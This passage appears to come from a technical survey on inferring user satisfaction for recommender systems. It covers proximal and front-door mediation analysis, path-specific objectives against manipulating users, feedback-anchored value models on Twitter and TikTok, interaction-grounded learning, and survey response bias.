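The theorem rules out this case by assuming that some bridge function exists and is never negative. A poor question can violate that assumption. Suppose people say yes with probability 0.6 in a good mood and 0.4 in a low one, and everything else is as before. The scores would then have to be 20 and −5. The formula gives a range from −1 to 0.92 days, which is narrower than the one from the better question but excludes the true value of 1.5. Because the analyst does not know the scores, she cannot tell from the survey answers that the assumption has failed. She still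 has to assume that the feed does not affect reporting.

### Mediators with hidden causes of their own

A mediator can also help when the app has not randomised the feed. Pearl's *front-door* method estimates the total effect of an action even if a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, as long as the entire effect passes through an unconfounded mediator. The analyst works out how the feed changes the mediator, then how the mediator changes activity among users with the same feed, and combines the two:

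P(*Y* = *y* | do(*A* = *a*)) = Σ_m P(*m* | *a*) Σ_a′ P(*y* | *a*′, *m*) P(*a*′)

Ghassami and colleagues extend this method to hidden mediators, using the same two proxies and the same conditions. They still require that no hidden cause affects both the mediator and either the feed or activity. The bad day in the previous section violates this requirement because it affects the feed, the user's mood and how much she uses the app.

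*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) allows for such a cause if the analyst has two proxies for it. The paper gives three alternative sets of assumptions, two of which lead to bridge functions. The third requires the two proxies and the outcome to be independent of each other given the feed, the mediator and the hidden cause. Under this third set, an argument related to Kruskal's theorem, like the three-indicator argument for mood, recovers the entire joint distribution except for the labels of the hidden groups.

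In one simulation, the true effect was 0.258. The ordinary front-door method gave about 0.16 regardless of sample size. With 3,000 observations, the new estimators averaged between 0.24 and 0.26. With 1,000, they were much less reliable. One averaged 260 billion, although the effect cannot exceed 1, because it divides by differences that can be close to zero in a small sample. Preventing the divisors from getting too small brought its average down to 0.33.

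Guo and colleagues' result requires a recorded mediator, which is still a problem for the video app. If the app records mood, their result applies even when bad days are a hidden confounder. Ghassami and colleagues' result allows mood to be hidden, but only if bad days don't confound it. Neither result covers an app that records neither mood nor bad days. The front-door method also requires the feed to affect activity only through the mediator, and a feed with cliffhangers would not meet this requirement.

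### Belief on two routes at once

Even a perfect mood sensor would not be enough to measure the natural indirect effect through mood if the feed also changes beliefs. In the app's graph, belief affects mood. Suppose it also affects activity directly, because worried users check the news. The analyst then has to adjust for belief, a common cause of mood and activity. But holding belief fixed removes part of the effect she wants to measure, the part that goes from the feed to belief, then to mood and then to activity.

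The definition of the effect requires belief to take two different values at once. Belief has to be what it would be with the new feed in order to carry the effect of the feed on mood, but what it would be with the ordinary feed in order to leave the direct route from belief to activity unchanged. Statisticians call such a variable a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their testimony. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the action can carry only one value of the action.

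Avin and colleagues proved when this problem arises. They consider *path-specific effects*, which count only the influence that travels along chosen routes and block the others. Such an effect is impossible to identify if some variable meets all of these conditions:

- an unblocked route leads from the action to the variable;
- an unblocked route leads from the variable to the outcome;
- a blocked route also leads from the variable to the outcome.

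If no variable meets them, and the graph has no hidden common causes, then experiments can identify the effect.

Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both treatments affect survival. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. She cannot find out, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, and she wants to block only the path through antibiotics. She can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

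When there is a recanting witness, an analyst can estimate a narrower effect. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) estimates only the effect that goes straight from the action to the mediator and then to the outcome. In the video app, this is the feed's effect on activity through changes in mood that do not come from changes in belief. It would exclude the case where a user becomes worried about the city, becomes miserable as a result, and then stops using the app.

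The calculation starts with the belief a user would have with the ordinary feed. The next step is to estimate the mood the new feed would produce in someone with that belief. The last is to estimate how active she would be with that belief and that mood, but otherwise with the ordinary feed. Earlier methods needed a record of belief for this. Wu and colleagues replace that record with two proxies and two linked bridge functions. The first function, fitted to users with the ordinary feed, turns a proxy for belief and the user's mood into a score that matches activity. The second, fitted to users with the new feed, averages that score over the moods the new feed produces. Averaging the result over the proxy values found with the ordinary feed gives the estimated activity.

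The method works even if a hidden common cause affects both belief and activity, but not if the feed directly changes what people report about their beliefs, because one proxy has to be independent of the feed given belief. It also needs a record of mood, so an app without the mood sensor would first have to measure mood another way.

### Rewarding some routes and not others

Farquhar and colleagues use path-specific effects to train recommenders. They want a system to gain nothing by influencing a "delicate" part of the user's state, such as her beliefs. Their reward, the *path-specific objective*, is the return that an action would have brought if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default action. If mood is the delicate state and the ordinary feed is the default, the reward for the new feed is *Y*(1, *M*(0)), the missing quantity from the start of this section.

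Training with this reward needs a value for the delicate state under the default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose it:

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would become under a trusted recommender | A good simulation of users |
| State | What it would become if it changed in its usual way | Knowledge of how it normally changes |
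| Fixed | What it was at the start | A record of that value, and little change since |

The baseline value must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly. If it doesn't, a rough baseline removes the incentive as completely as an accurate one, because the action can no longer affect the reward through the delicate state. An inaccurate baseline can still make the system serve users worse, since it chooses videos for someone with beliefs the user may not hold.

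A system trained like this can still exploit changes that happen for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short way, and the agent could push them into a river. The reward holds the person's position fixed, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short way. A recommender that updated its fixed baseline every evening would likewise treat an accidental fright as a fact about the user and adapt to it.

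#### The recommender simulation

Their larger test has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 competing recommenders. How likely a user is to click on an article depends on her preferences. Clicking makes her more loyal, and seeing any type of article makes her like that type a little more. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. With an ordinary reward, this selection favours recommenders that make users' tastes more predictable.

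Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for selection, calculating it as if users' preferences had followed the baseline. All three baselines reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster, even without an incentive to do so.

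#### Effects over several steps

The simulation can replay the same user under a different recommender, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments with real users cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. They cite a criterion from Avin and colleagues, under which an effect is unidentifiable when some variable has both blocked and unblocked routes to the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues add a stray "no" when they restate it, making the effect unidentifiable when no such variable exists, but their example fits the original criterion.

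Suppose tonight's feed leads each user to follow either a news channel or a drama channel. Tomorrow, news followers will be worried about the city and drama followers will be calm. Users click 10 times if their belief suits their channel (worried with news, calm with drama) and 4 times otherwise. The designer wants to measure the feed's effect on tomorrow's clicks through the choice of channel but not through belief. The channel is a recanting witness, because it affects clicks both directly and through belief.

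With either feed, half the users follow news and half follow drama. The feed may have no influence on the choice, or the new feed may make every user choose the opposite of what she would otherwise have chosen. In both cases, everyone's belief suits her channel, so everyone clicks 10 times with either feed. Even an experimenter who also assigned channels and beliefs at random would get the same results in both cases.

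The path-specific objective still differs, because it combines the channel a user follows after the new feed with the belief she would have had after the ordinary one. The new feed gets 10 clicks if it does not influence the choice, since the channel and the belief then match, and 4 if it reverses every choice, since they then never match. To tell which case holds, the designer would need to know what the same user would do with each feed on the same evening. Showing her the other feed a day later would help only if nothing relevant about her had changed.

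*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) proves that pairs of models like these exist in general, including in graphs with hidden common causes. Splitting the action into separate parts, as in the trial with cliffhangers but no humour, does not solve the problem, because *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* shows that this strategy can replace cross-world quantities only when there is no recanting witness. The designer has to add assumptions about how a user's responses to different feeds are related. Farquhar and colleagues note that such assumptions are easy to build into a simulated environment, and that weaker ones may be enough to bound the effect.

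#### A delicate state that nobody records

The simulation also stores every user's preferences as numbers. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues consider a delicate state that is partly hidden from the agent. The agent then cannot compute its own objective, and the designer can compute it only if he knows the hidden part.

The designer of a real app does not know users' moods or beliefs and has to rely on proxies, so any error in the proxies becomes an error in the reward. In the worked example, the new feed adds two active days, 1.5 of them through mood. If the designer treats mood as delicate, the feed should get credit for only the other 0.5. If the designer also treats the survey answer as mood itself, the feed gets credit for 1.625 days, including 1.125 that come through mood. A recommender trained on that reward would still gain from influencing how users feel, which the designer chose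 the objective to prevent.

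## Anchoring the model with explicit feedback

Milli and colleagues assume that a Twitter user who presses "See less often" on a tweet does not value it. They use this assumption as an anchor to estimate how likely a user is to value any tweet, given everything else she did with it. Their hidden state has only two levels, valued and not valued.

### How one button gives meaning to other actions

Suppose that users of the video app press the button on 5 per cent of the videos they see, never on one they value, and that they value half of all videos. They therefore press it on 10 per cent of the videos they don't value. Suppose also that pressing the button is related to other actions only through whether the user values the video.

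If users press the button on 3 per cent of the videos they click, then 30 per cent of clicked videos must be unvalued, because a tenth of 30 per cent is 3 per cent. Users value the other 70 per cent. For any action *b*, the same reasoning gives

P(valued | *b*) = 1 − P(unvalued) × P(press | *b*) / P(press)

The app can compute both press rates from its logs, but it has to assume the share of videos that users don't value.

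| Action | Press rate | P(valued), if users value half | P(valued), if users value a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 3% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Share | 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Sharing is better evidence of value than clicking under either assumption, and an app that only ranks videos needs only that ordering. This is why Milli and colleagues accept an assumed value of one half. But some decisions depend on the probabilities themselves. If the app sends a notification only when the probability of value is above 0.6, a click is enough evidence under only one of the assumptions.

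### The general method

Real actions are more entangled than this, since a user may click a video to find out what it is and then press the button. Milli and colleagues draw the links between actions as a graph and require three things of the anchor:

- *Sensitivity to value.* Whatever else the user did, she is more likely, or less likely, to press the button on an item she values than on one she doesn't.
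- *No children.* Pressing the button does not affect any other recorded action. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
- *One-sided independence.* Among items with a press, the share that users value does not depend on the other actions that influence pressing. A press after a click is as good a sign as a press without one.

If users never press the button on an item they value, one-sided independence holds automatically, because the share is zero in every group.

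The theorem needs only sensitivity. It states that two things together determine the probability of value given all the recorded actions: the joint distribution of those actions, and the probability of a press at each level of value for each pattern of other actions. To see why, take one pattern *b*, such as a click without a share. Let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the unknown proportions of all items that show this pattern and are valued or unvalued, and let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the corresponding press probabilities. Then

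P(press, *b*) = *q*₁*m*₁ + *q*₀*m*₀

P(no press, *b*) = (1 − *q*₁)*m*₁ + (1 − *q*₀)*m*₀

The logs supply the left-hand sides, leaving two equations with two unknowns. Solving them means inverting a two-by-two matrix, which is possible exactly when *q*₁ and *q*₀ differ. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ were equal, both equations would give only the sum of *m*₁ and *m*₀.

The analyst does not know *q*₁ and *q*₀, and the other two conditions let her calculate them. If the button has no children, its press rate depends only on its direct causes in the graph. One-sided independence then reduces what she must supply to four distributions:

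1. The joint distribution of the recorded actions, which she takes from the logs.
2. The share of items that users value. Milli and colleagues assume one half.
3. The probability that a user values an item on which she presses the button. They assume zero.
4. How often the actions that influence pressing occur with valued and with unvalued items.

The last of these is the hardest, because the logs don't record what users value. Milli and colleagues compare notifications that Twitter sent at random with notifications that its algorithm chose, and assume that users value none of the random ones and half of the algorithmic ones. Suppose users click 10 per cent of the random notifications and 20 per cent of the algorithmic ones. They should also click 10 per cent of the algorithmic notifications they don't value, so they must click 30 per cent of the ones they do value to bring the average to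 20 per cent.

The analyst can now work out the press rates. For clicked, unvalued items, the rate is the share of items with both a click and a press divided by the share that are clicked and unvalued. She then solves the pair of equations for each remaining action, taking causes before their effects.

### Results on Twitter

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data on how Twitter users responded to algorithmic notifications. A user can open a notification from her phone's home screen, or see it in a tab inside the app and click it there. She can then reply, retweet, mark the tweet as a favourite or watch a video. The "See less often" button appears in the tab, and she can opt out of phone notifications altogether at any time. In the graph, value affects every action except looking at the tab, because people look at it for many other reasons.

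The paper compares three graphs. The first, naive graph treats all actions as independent given value. The second adds arrows wherever one action is technically required for another. The third, full graph also has arrows from clicking and opening to the button. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a tweet, given each action.

| Action | Naive graph | Without links to the button | Full graph |
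|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Watch video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Open | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Click | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opt out | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |

The naive graph must be wrong, because it gives a negative probability, −1.194. By the formula for the video app, this value means that users pressed the button about 4.4 times as often on notifications they clicked as on notifications in general. Milli and colleagues suggest that people click to learn what a tweet contains before judging it. The second graph still leaves out this habit, and it gives most actions probabilities below the assumed half, which makes them evidence against value. With the full graph, opting out is the only action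 that counts as evidence against value.

In the full graph, a long session in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened the notification from her phone (0.906), but not if she clicked it in the tab (0.641), where she was already using the app.

However, the figure of 0.652 for a click does not depend on the button. Clicking is one of the actions that influence pressing, so the analyst has already supplied its rate for valued and unvalued notifications. With the click rates of 10 and 20 per cent above, the probability of value given a click is 0.75 without any button data. If the analyst had assumed that users value a fifth of random notifications rather than none, the same click rates would have given 0.92.

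Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value. The model would then count the algorithm's success at attracting clicks as evidence that clicks show value, which is the mistake the method is supposed to prevent.

Some of the other figures also need careful interpretation. The formula gives exactly 1 for quoting if nobody who quoted a tweet also pressed the button, which may only mean that both actions are rare. Lingering for more than 20 seconds ranks above marking a favourite, although people also linger on tweets that infuriate them. Milli and colleagues added the links to the button after the second graph gave results they found unreasonable. The data supported the change, since users pressed the button more often after clicking, but the sensible order of the final results is weaker evidence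 than if they had fixed the graph in advance.

### When the button misleads

People press the same button for different reasons. Milli and colleagues rejected the favourite button as an anchor because Twitter users also press it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. "See less often" is a clearer signal, but someone may press it on a good video because she has already seen it.

The logs limit how large this kind of error can be. In the video app, if one press in twenty falls on a valued video, the probability of value rises from 0.70 to 0.72 for a click and from 0.95 to 1 for a share. A higher error rate would push the probability for a share above 1, so one in twenty is the maximum if value is the only link between pressing and sharing.

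The estimate also becomes unstable if users rarely press the button. If they pressed it a hundred times less often, on one video in 2,000, the app would receive an average of only 0.1 presses per 2,000 shared videos. It would usually receive none, and would then estimate that users value everything they share. A single press would lower the estimate to 0.5.

Users also differ in how often they press buttons. If half of them never press "See less often" and do almost all the clicking, presses after clicks will be rare, and clicks will look valuable regardless of what those users think of the videos. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) try to remove the effect of such habits from a model of YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. They first predict each response from the length of the video, the session and the user's general tendencies. They then explain what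 remains with three hidden states: how much the user consumes, how actively she responds, and whether her response is positive or negative.

Chang and colleagues need less from explicit feedback than Milli and colleagues do. They use negative feedback and survey answers only to determine which end of the third scale is good, so the result is a score, not a probability of value. In a randomised test, the new model raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. In three separate training runs, videos that users liked and videos that got negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the third scale. The similar gaps show that the scale is stable, but they are weak evidence that it measures what people value, because the model was trained on those same responses.

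Even if everyone uses a button in the same way, the designer decides what counts as value by choosing that button as the anchor. With "See less often" as the anchor, the model treats a video as valued if it resembles those that users don't ask to see less of. An anxious user who can't stop watching crime videos may never press the button, and the model will count those videos as valued. With a button for reporting abuse, almost everything would count as valued. Milli and colleagues regard this choice as an advantage of the method because the designer has to make it openly. A company that sets weights for clicks, replies and retweets by hand makes a similar choice without stating it.

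### Learning what feedback means

*Interaction-grounded learning* aims to infer what feedback means from the interaction itself. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) proves that a system can learn to please a user without observing her satisfaction, under three assumptions. The feedback must carry information about her satisfaction. It must depend on the system's action and the situation only through her satisfaction. Random actions must seldom satisfy her. Without an assumption like the third, a model that swapped "satisfied" and "not satisfied" would predict the same data, like the models with swapped labels in the second section.

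For a recommender, these assumptions would mean that all users express satisfaction in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) allows users to differ from one another, but assumes that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way for every item. It also distinguishes three states: satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied.

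Their method trains a model to guess which item a user saw, given her response. Suppose the app shows her one of ten videos at random, and she would enjoy one, hate one and be indifferent to the other eight. If she scrolls past, as she does only when she is indifferent, the probability of each of those eight rises only from 1/10 to 1/8. If she comments, which she does only on videos she enjoys, the probability of the one she enjoys rises to 1.

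The method infers a strong reaction whenever the response more than doubles the probability of the item shown. Indifference can never do this if more than half of random items leave her indifferent:

P(item | indifferent) = P(indifferent | item) P(item) / P(indifferent) ≤ 2 P(item)

A strong reaction could still mean love or hate, so the method also needs an anchor, such as a dislike button that users never press when satisfied, even if they often don't press it when dissatisfied. A strong reaction without a dislike earns the recommender a reward of 1, and one with a dislike earns −1/α, where α is the assumed share of hated items on which users press the button. If α is 0.2, a hated video earns −5 one time in five and 1 otherwise. The average of −0.2 is below the reward of 0 for indifference, so the recommender learns to avoid such videos.

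An earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users who skipped 80 per cent of the items they hated and pressed dislike on the rest. The recommender still learned to avoid the items users hated. It learned more slowly when dislikes were rarer, but eventually did as well.

Real users may be harder for the method because it assumes the same α for everyone. Maghakian and colleagues cite evidence that men are more likely than women to dislike videos on YouTube. If a user presses dislike on only one in twenty of the videos she hates, then with α set to 0.2 those videos would receive an average reward of 0.70, and the recommender would show her more of them.

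Maghakian and colleagues also tested the method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The figures below are relative to a recommender using a reward that engineers had tuned by hand, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
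| Three hidden states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |

The two-state version can't distinguish love from hate, and it increased dislikes by a third. Maghakian and colleagues write in their discussion that the three-state version outperforms the hand-tuned reward, but all three of its intervals include 1, and elsewhere in the paper they call the two equivalent. Performing about as well without hand-tuning would still be useful.

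In a separate comparison, dislikes under the three-state method were 0.918 times the baseline level, while dislikes under a recommender trained on clicks were 1.311 times the same baseline. The three-state method treats dislikes as bad and was trained to reduce them, so this result shows that it did so but does not establish that users were more satisfied.

They also simulated readers of five American news outlets on Facebook, using the "angry" reaction as the negative signal. Their method served all five groups about equally well, whereas rewarding comments increased dissatisfaction in three of them. But the researchers had constructed the readers' "true" satisfaction partly from reactions to the posts. A reader may also be angry about the corruption an article exposes but glad to have read it.

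A user of the video app might press "like" on comedies she enjoys but not on a burglary report she is glad to have seen. The method doesn't allow for this because it requires her to express satisfaction the same way for every item. It also requires each response to come from only one state, so a click can't mean satisfaction one evening and idle curiosity the next. Maghakian and colleagues concede that real data violate this second condition, since people sometimes press things by accident. Milli and colleagues avoid the condition by treating a click as evidence that changes the probability that the user values the item.

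Later papers supply guarantees that the original recommender method lacked. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that with a fixed threshold, a small error in the estimated probability can flip the inferred reward from 0 to 1. They replace the threshold with a gradual slope and prove that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds. In a test with images of digits, the slope raised accuracy from 89.4 to 90.3 per cent, but results varied by about 4 points between runs. For a test with text feedback, they had a language model play a user and told it whether to be satisfied, which probably made the feedback easier to interpret than real messages.

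*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations in which the user reacts only to the final reply. The average reward reached 0.95 out of 1 on about 3,700 restaurant and film booking dialogues, for which a language model wrote the wrong answers.

At some points in a conversation, every possible reply would get the same reaction, for example when an assistant can only answer "I don't know". The feedback then can't show how satisfied the user is, so the designer has to assume a value for satisfaction, much as Milli and colleagues had to for random notifications. If that value is too high, the assistant will learn to steer conversations towards "I don't know".

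## Anchoring the model with surveys

A "See less often" button produces data only when a user presses it. With a survey, the app chooses whom to ask, about which video, and when, and users can give positive feedback as well as negative. But few people answer, because they opened the app to watch videos. Platforms therefore use the answers mainly to train a model that predicts what everyone else would have said.

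### From a few answers to a score for every video

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, describe such a model at Google, where users answer roughly 2 per cent of the surveys they see. It works in four steps:

1. The system picks an item from a user's recent history and asks how satisfied she was with it.
2. It links her answer to its records about her, the item and the occasion, such as her favourite topics, the item's age and the time of day.
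3. A neural network learns to predict the answer from those records.
4. The network scores each item that the system might show, and the system ranks items by combining this score with predictions of engagement.

The score estimates the average answer among people with similar records. If 70 per cent of those who watch a crime video to the end late at night say they were satisfied, the model gives 0.7 to every such view, even when the viewer wasn't satisfied. The surveys also cover only videos that people chose to watch, so the model has to extrapolate to those they would have skipped.

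The wording of a survey question determines which state the model learns about. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses two surveys that TikTok shows between videos. In one, users say whether they liked the video they just watched. In the other, they say whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and those who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as violence or sexual content. A user can like a video and still think it unsuitable, so the model predicts the answers separately.

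A survey can also help interpret the logs without asking about particular videos. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, asked 6,644 people in one survey and 3,864 in another about everyday situations, such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video. Many described continuing with something after realising that it wasn't interesting, which the researchers call "tolerance". The researchers kept their labels out of the questions, so respondents did not have to know what "tolerance" meant.

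Zou and colleagues then looked for matching patterns in the logs and changed how a recommender used them in training, so that tolerated views no longer counted as ordinary interest. In a field test on a video platform with millions of users, the share who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67 per cent. This supports relabelling as a way to keep users, but it is weaker evidence that the relabelled views were the ones people regretted, because the outcome was again a count of visits.

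### Asking at random moments

In the Google and TikTok surveys, users answer questions about a video after watching it. In *experience sampling*, people receive phone prompts at random moments and report how they feel right then. The two methods can produce different results for the same evening.

Suppose a user watches nine one-minute comedies and an eleven-minute documentary. While watching, she would rate each comedy 7 out of 10 and the documentary 3. If the app asked her at random moments, her ratings would average 4.8, because she spends more than half her time on the documentary. If it asked about randomly chosen videos, they would average 6.6, even if she remembered each video perfectly. If it asked about the evening as a whole, her answer would depend on memory, which tends to favour intense moments and the ending, so she might give a lower rating if the documentary came last than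 if it came first.

Experience sampling comes closer than recalled satisfaction to measuring experience as defined in the user model. Recalled satisfaction may still better predict what a user will choose tomorrow, since she chooses from memory.

The timing of survey prompts needs as much care as their wording. Prompts that appear only while the app is open miss the hours after a user closes it, when a crime-heavy feed might affect her mood. Someone who watches for 100 minutes a day also receives ten times as many prompts as someone who watches for ten, so an unweighted average describes the average minute of viewing. To describe the average user, the analyst has to give each person equal weight. A prompt in the middle of a film also interrupts the experience it is meant to measure.

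### Who answers

Suppose that 60 per cent of users are satisfied, and that 10 per cent of satisfied users answer the survey but only 5 per cent of dissatisfied users do. Satisfied respondents then make up 6 per cent of all users and dissatisfied respondents 2 per cent, so 75 per cent of respondents are satisfied. Sending out more surveys would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

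People choose what to rate by how much they like it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked users of a music service about this in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, and 64.85 per cent said their preferences affect whether they rate a song. Most tended to rate songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about. At Google, Christakopoulou and colleagues found higher response rates where satisfaction scores were higher.

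#### Reweighting by predicted response

Both companies try to correct for this with the inverse propensity weighting described earlier for randomised feeds. A second model predicts how likely each user is to answer, and answers from users who were unlikely to respond get more weight.

Weighting works if the recorded features account for the link between satisfaction and answering the survey. Suppose half of the users are frequent users and half are occasional users, and 80 per cent of the frequent users and 40 per cent of the occasional users are satisfied. If 10 per cent of frequent users and 5 per cent of occasional users answer, whether or not they are satisfied, the satisfaction rate in the raw survey is 67 per cent, and weighting corrects it to the true rate of 60 per cent.

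The weights do much less if satisfaction itself affects who answers. With the original rates of 10 per cent for satisfied users and 5 per cent for the others, the figures are:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Answer the survey | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| Satisfied, among those who answer | 89% | 57% | 75% |
| Satisfied, after reweighting | 89% | 57% | 73% |

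The response model here predicts the response rates exactly, at 9 and 7 per cent. But within each group, satisfied users still answer twice as often, and the app has no record of which non-respondents were satisfied. Christakopoulou and colleagues draw a causal graph in which an unrecorded preference affects both whether users answer and what they answer. Their weights use only recorded features, so they can remove only the bias that those features explain.

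#### Results at TikTok and Google

Yu and colleagues judge their model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For the satisfaction survey, a positive example is an answer of "I don't like it". Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Survey | Original model | With reweighting | Better network | Better network and reweighting |
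|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.7416 | 0.7664 | 0.7720 | 0.7722 |
| Sexual content | 0.7531 | 0.7808 | 0.7956 | 0.7966 |
| Inappropriate content | 0.7846 | 0.7963 | 0.8040 | 0.8061 |

Reweighting improved the original model by one to three points, but added 0.2 points or less after the engineers had improved the network in other ways. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, reweighting the original model raised the AUC for satisfaction from 0.71 to 0.855. Yu and colleagues take this as support for the method, but they could calculate the AUC only from users in that group who did answer. In the example above, a model could predict every submitted answer correctly and still overstate satisfaction by 13 points.

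In randomised tests on the platform, the reweighted model reduced the share of survey answers that complained of sexual content by 1.44 per cent, and of inappropriate content by 3.53 per cent. After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent. The falls in reports and dislikes are more convincing because they do not depend on who answers surveys, although they do depend on which users choose to report or dislike content.

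Christakopoulou and colleagues limited their weights to the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because a few very large weights would have made the model unstable. As a result, the people least likely to answer count for less than the theory requires. In a live test, their model reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, and most in groups of users with low response rates. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly in the group with the highest rate. They had assigned users to groups at random before sorting the groups by response rate, so some of the differences in rate must be due to chance.

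#### What the silent users might have said

Another approach is to predict the missing answers from richer data. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) trained a neural network on rated conversations from a customer chat service and applied it to the unrated ones. The network predicted that most customers who gave no rating were dissatisfied, unlike those who did. A transcript is probably a better predictor of satisfaction than age or location. But the network learned only from customers who gave ratings, so its predictions still depend on the assumption that customers who gave none felt the same way as those who did when their transcripts were the same.

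In the example, 92 per cent of users did not answer the survey, so without further assumptions the share of satisfied users could be anywhere between 6 and 98 per cent. If we assume that satisfied users are at least as likely to answer as other users, and at most twice as likely, the range narrows to between 60 and 75 per cent.

A small random sample with a high response rate would narrow the range further. Suppose the app pays 1,000 randomly chosen users to reply, 80 per cent do, and 62 per cent of those are satisfied. The share for the whole sample is then between about 50 per cent, if none of the other 200 users are satisfied, and about 70 per cent, if all of them are. The app can therefore rule out the 75 per cent from its much larger survey.

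Randomising the feed does not remove non-response bias from optional surveys, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. The paper proposes treating the users who don't respond in each group as a separate missing-data problem. Suppose that 60 per cent of users in each group are satisfied, and that 10 per cent of satisfied users answer the survey. Among dissatisfied users, 5 per cent answer with the old feed but only 2.5 per cent with the new one, because they close the app sooner. The survey will then show 75 per cent satisfaction with the old feed and 86 per cent with the new one.

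#### Careless answers

Payment and pressure produce more answers, but some are careless. According to *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), as little as 5 per cent careless responding can invalidate a study's findings. Careless answers especially distort estimates of rare problems. If 2 per cent of viewers find a video inappropriate and 5 per cent of respondents answer yes or no at random, 4.4 per cent will say it is inappropriate, and more than half of those complaints will be random. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their users may answer at random and leave the problem to future work.

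### How people use the scale

Even if everyone answers honestly, the steps on a scale may not represent equal differences. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" are almost never enough to tell which of two groups is happier on average.

| | Ordinary feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20% | 30% |
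| Pretty happy | 60% | 35% |
| Very happy | 20% | 35% |
| Average, scored 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Average, scored 1, 2.6, 3 | 2.36 | 2.26 |

The new feed scores higher if "pretty happy" lies halfway between the other answers, and lower if it lies closer to "very happy". Both scorings keep the answers in order, as squaring the mood scores did earlier, and the survey does not show which is right.

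A common remedy is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and to estimate the two averages. Bond and Lang show that this settles the order only if the two curves have exactly the same variance. Suppose one group has mean 0.2 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0 and variance 1.4. Happiness has no natural unit, so an analyst could equally well measure it as e^(*cx*), where *x* is the original value and *c* is any positive number. This leaves every individual in the same order. The average on the new scale is

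e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2)

where μ is the group's mean and σ² its variance. With *c* = 2, the first group averages 11.0 and the second 16.4, so the order has reversed. If the happier group had the larger variance, the scale −e^(−*cx*) would reverse it. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each, using transformations they consider plausible.

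#### How strange the scale would have to be

The replies mostly accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. In the example, the new feed loses only if "pretty happy" scores above 2.2. An experiment could test whether people space the answers that unevenly.

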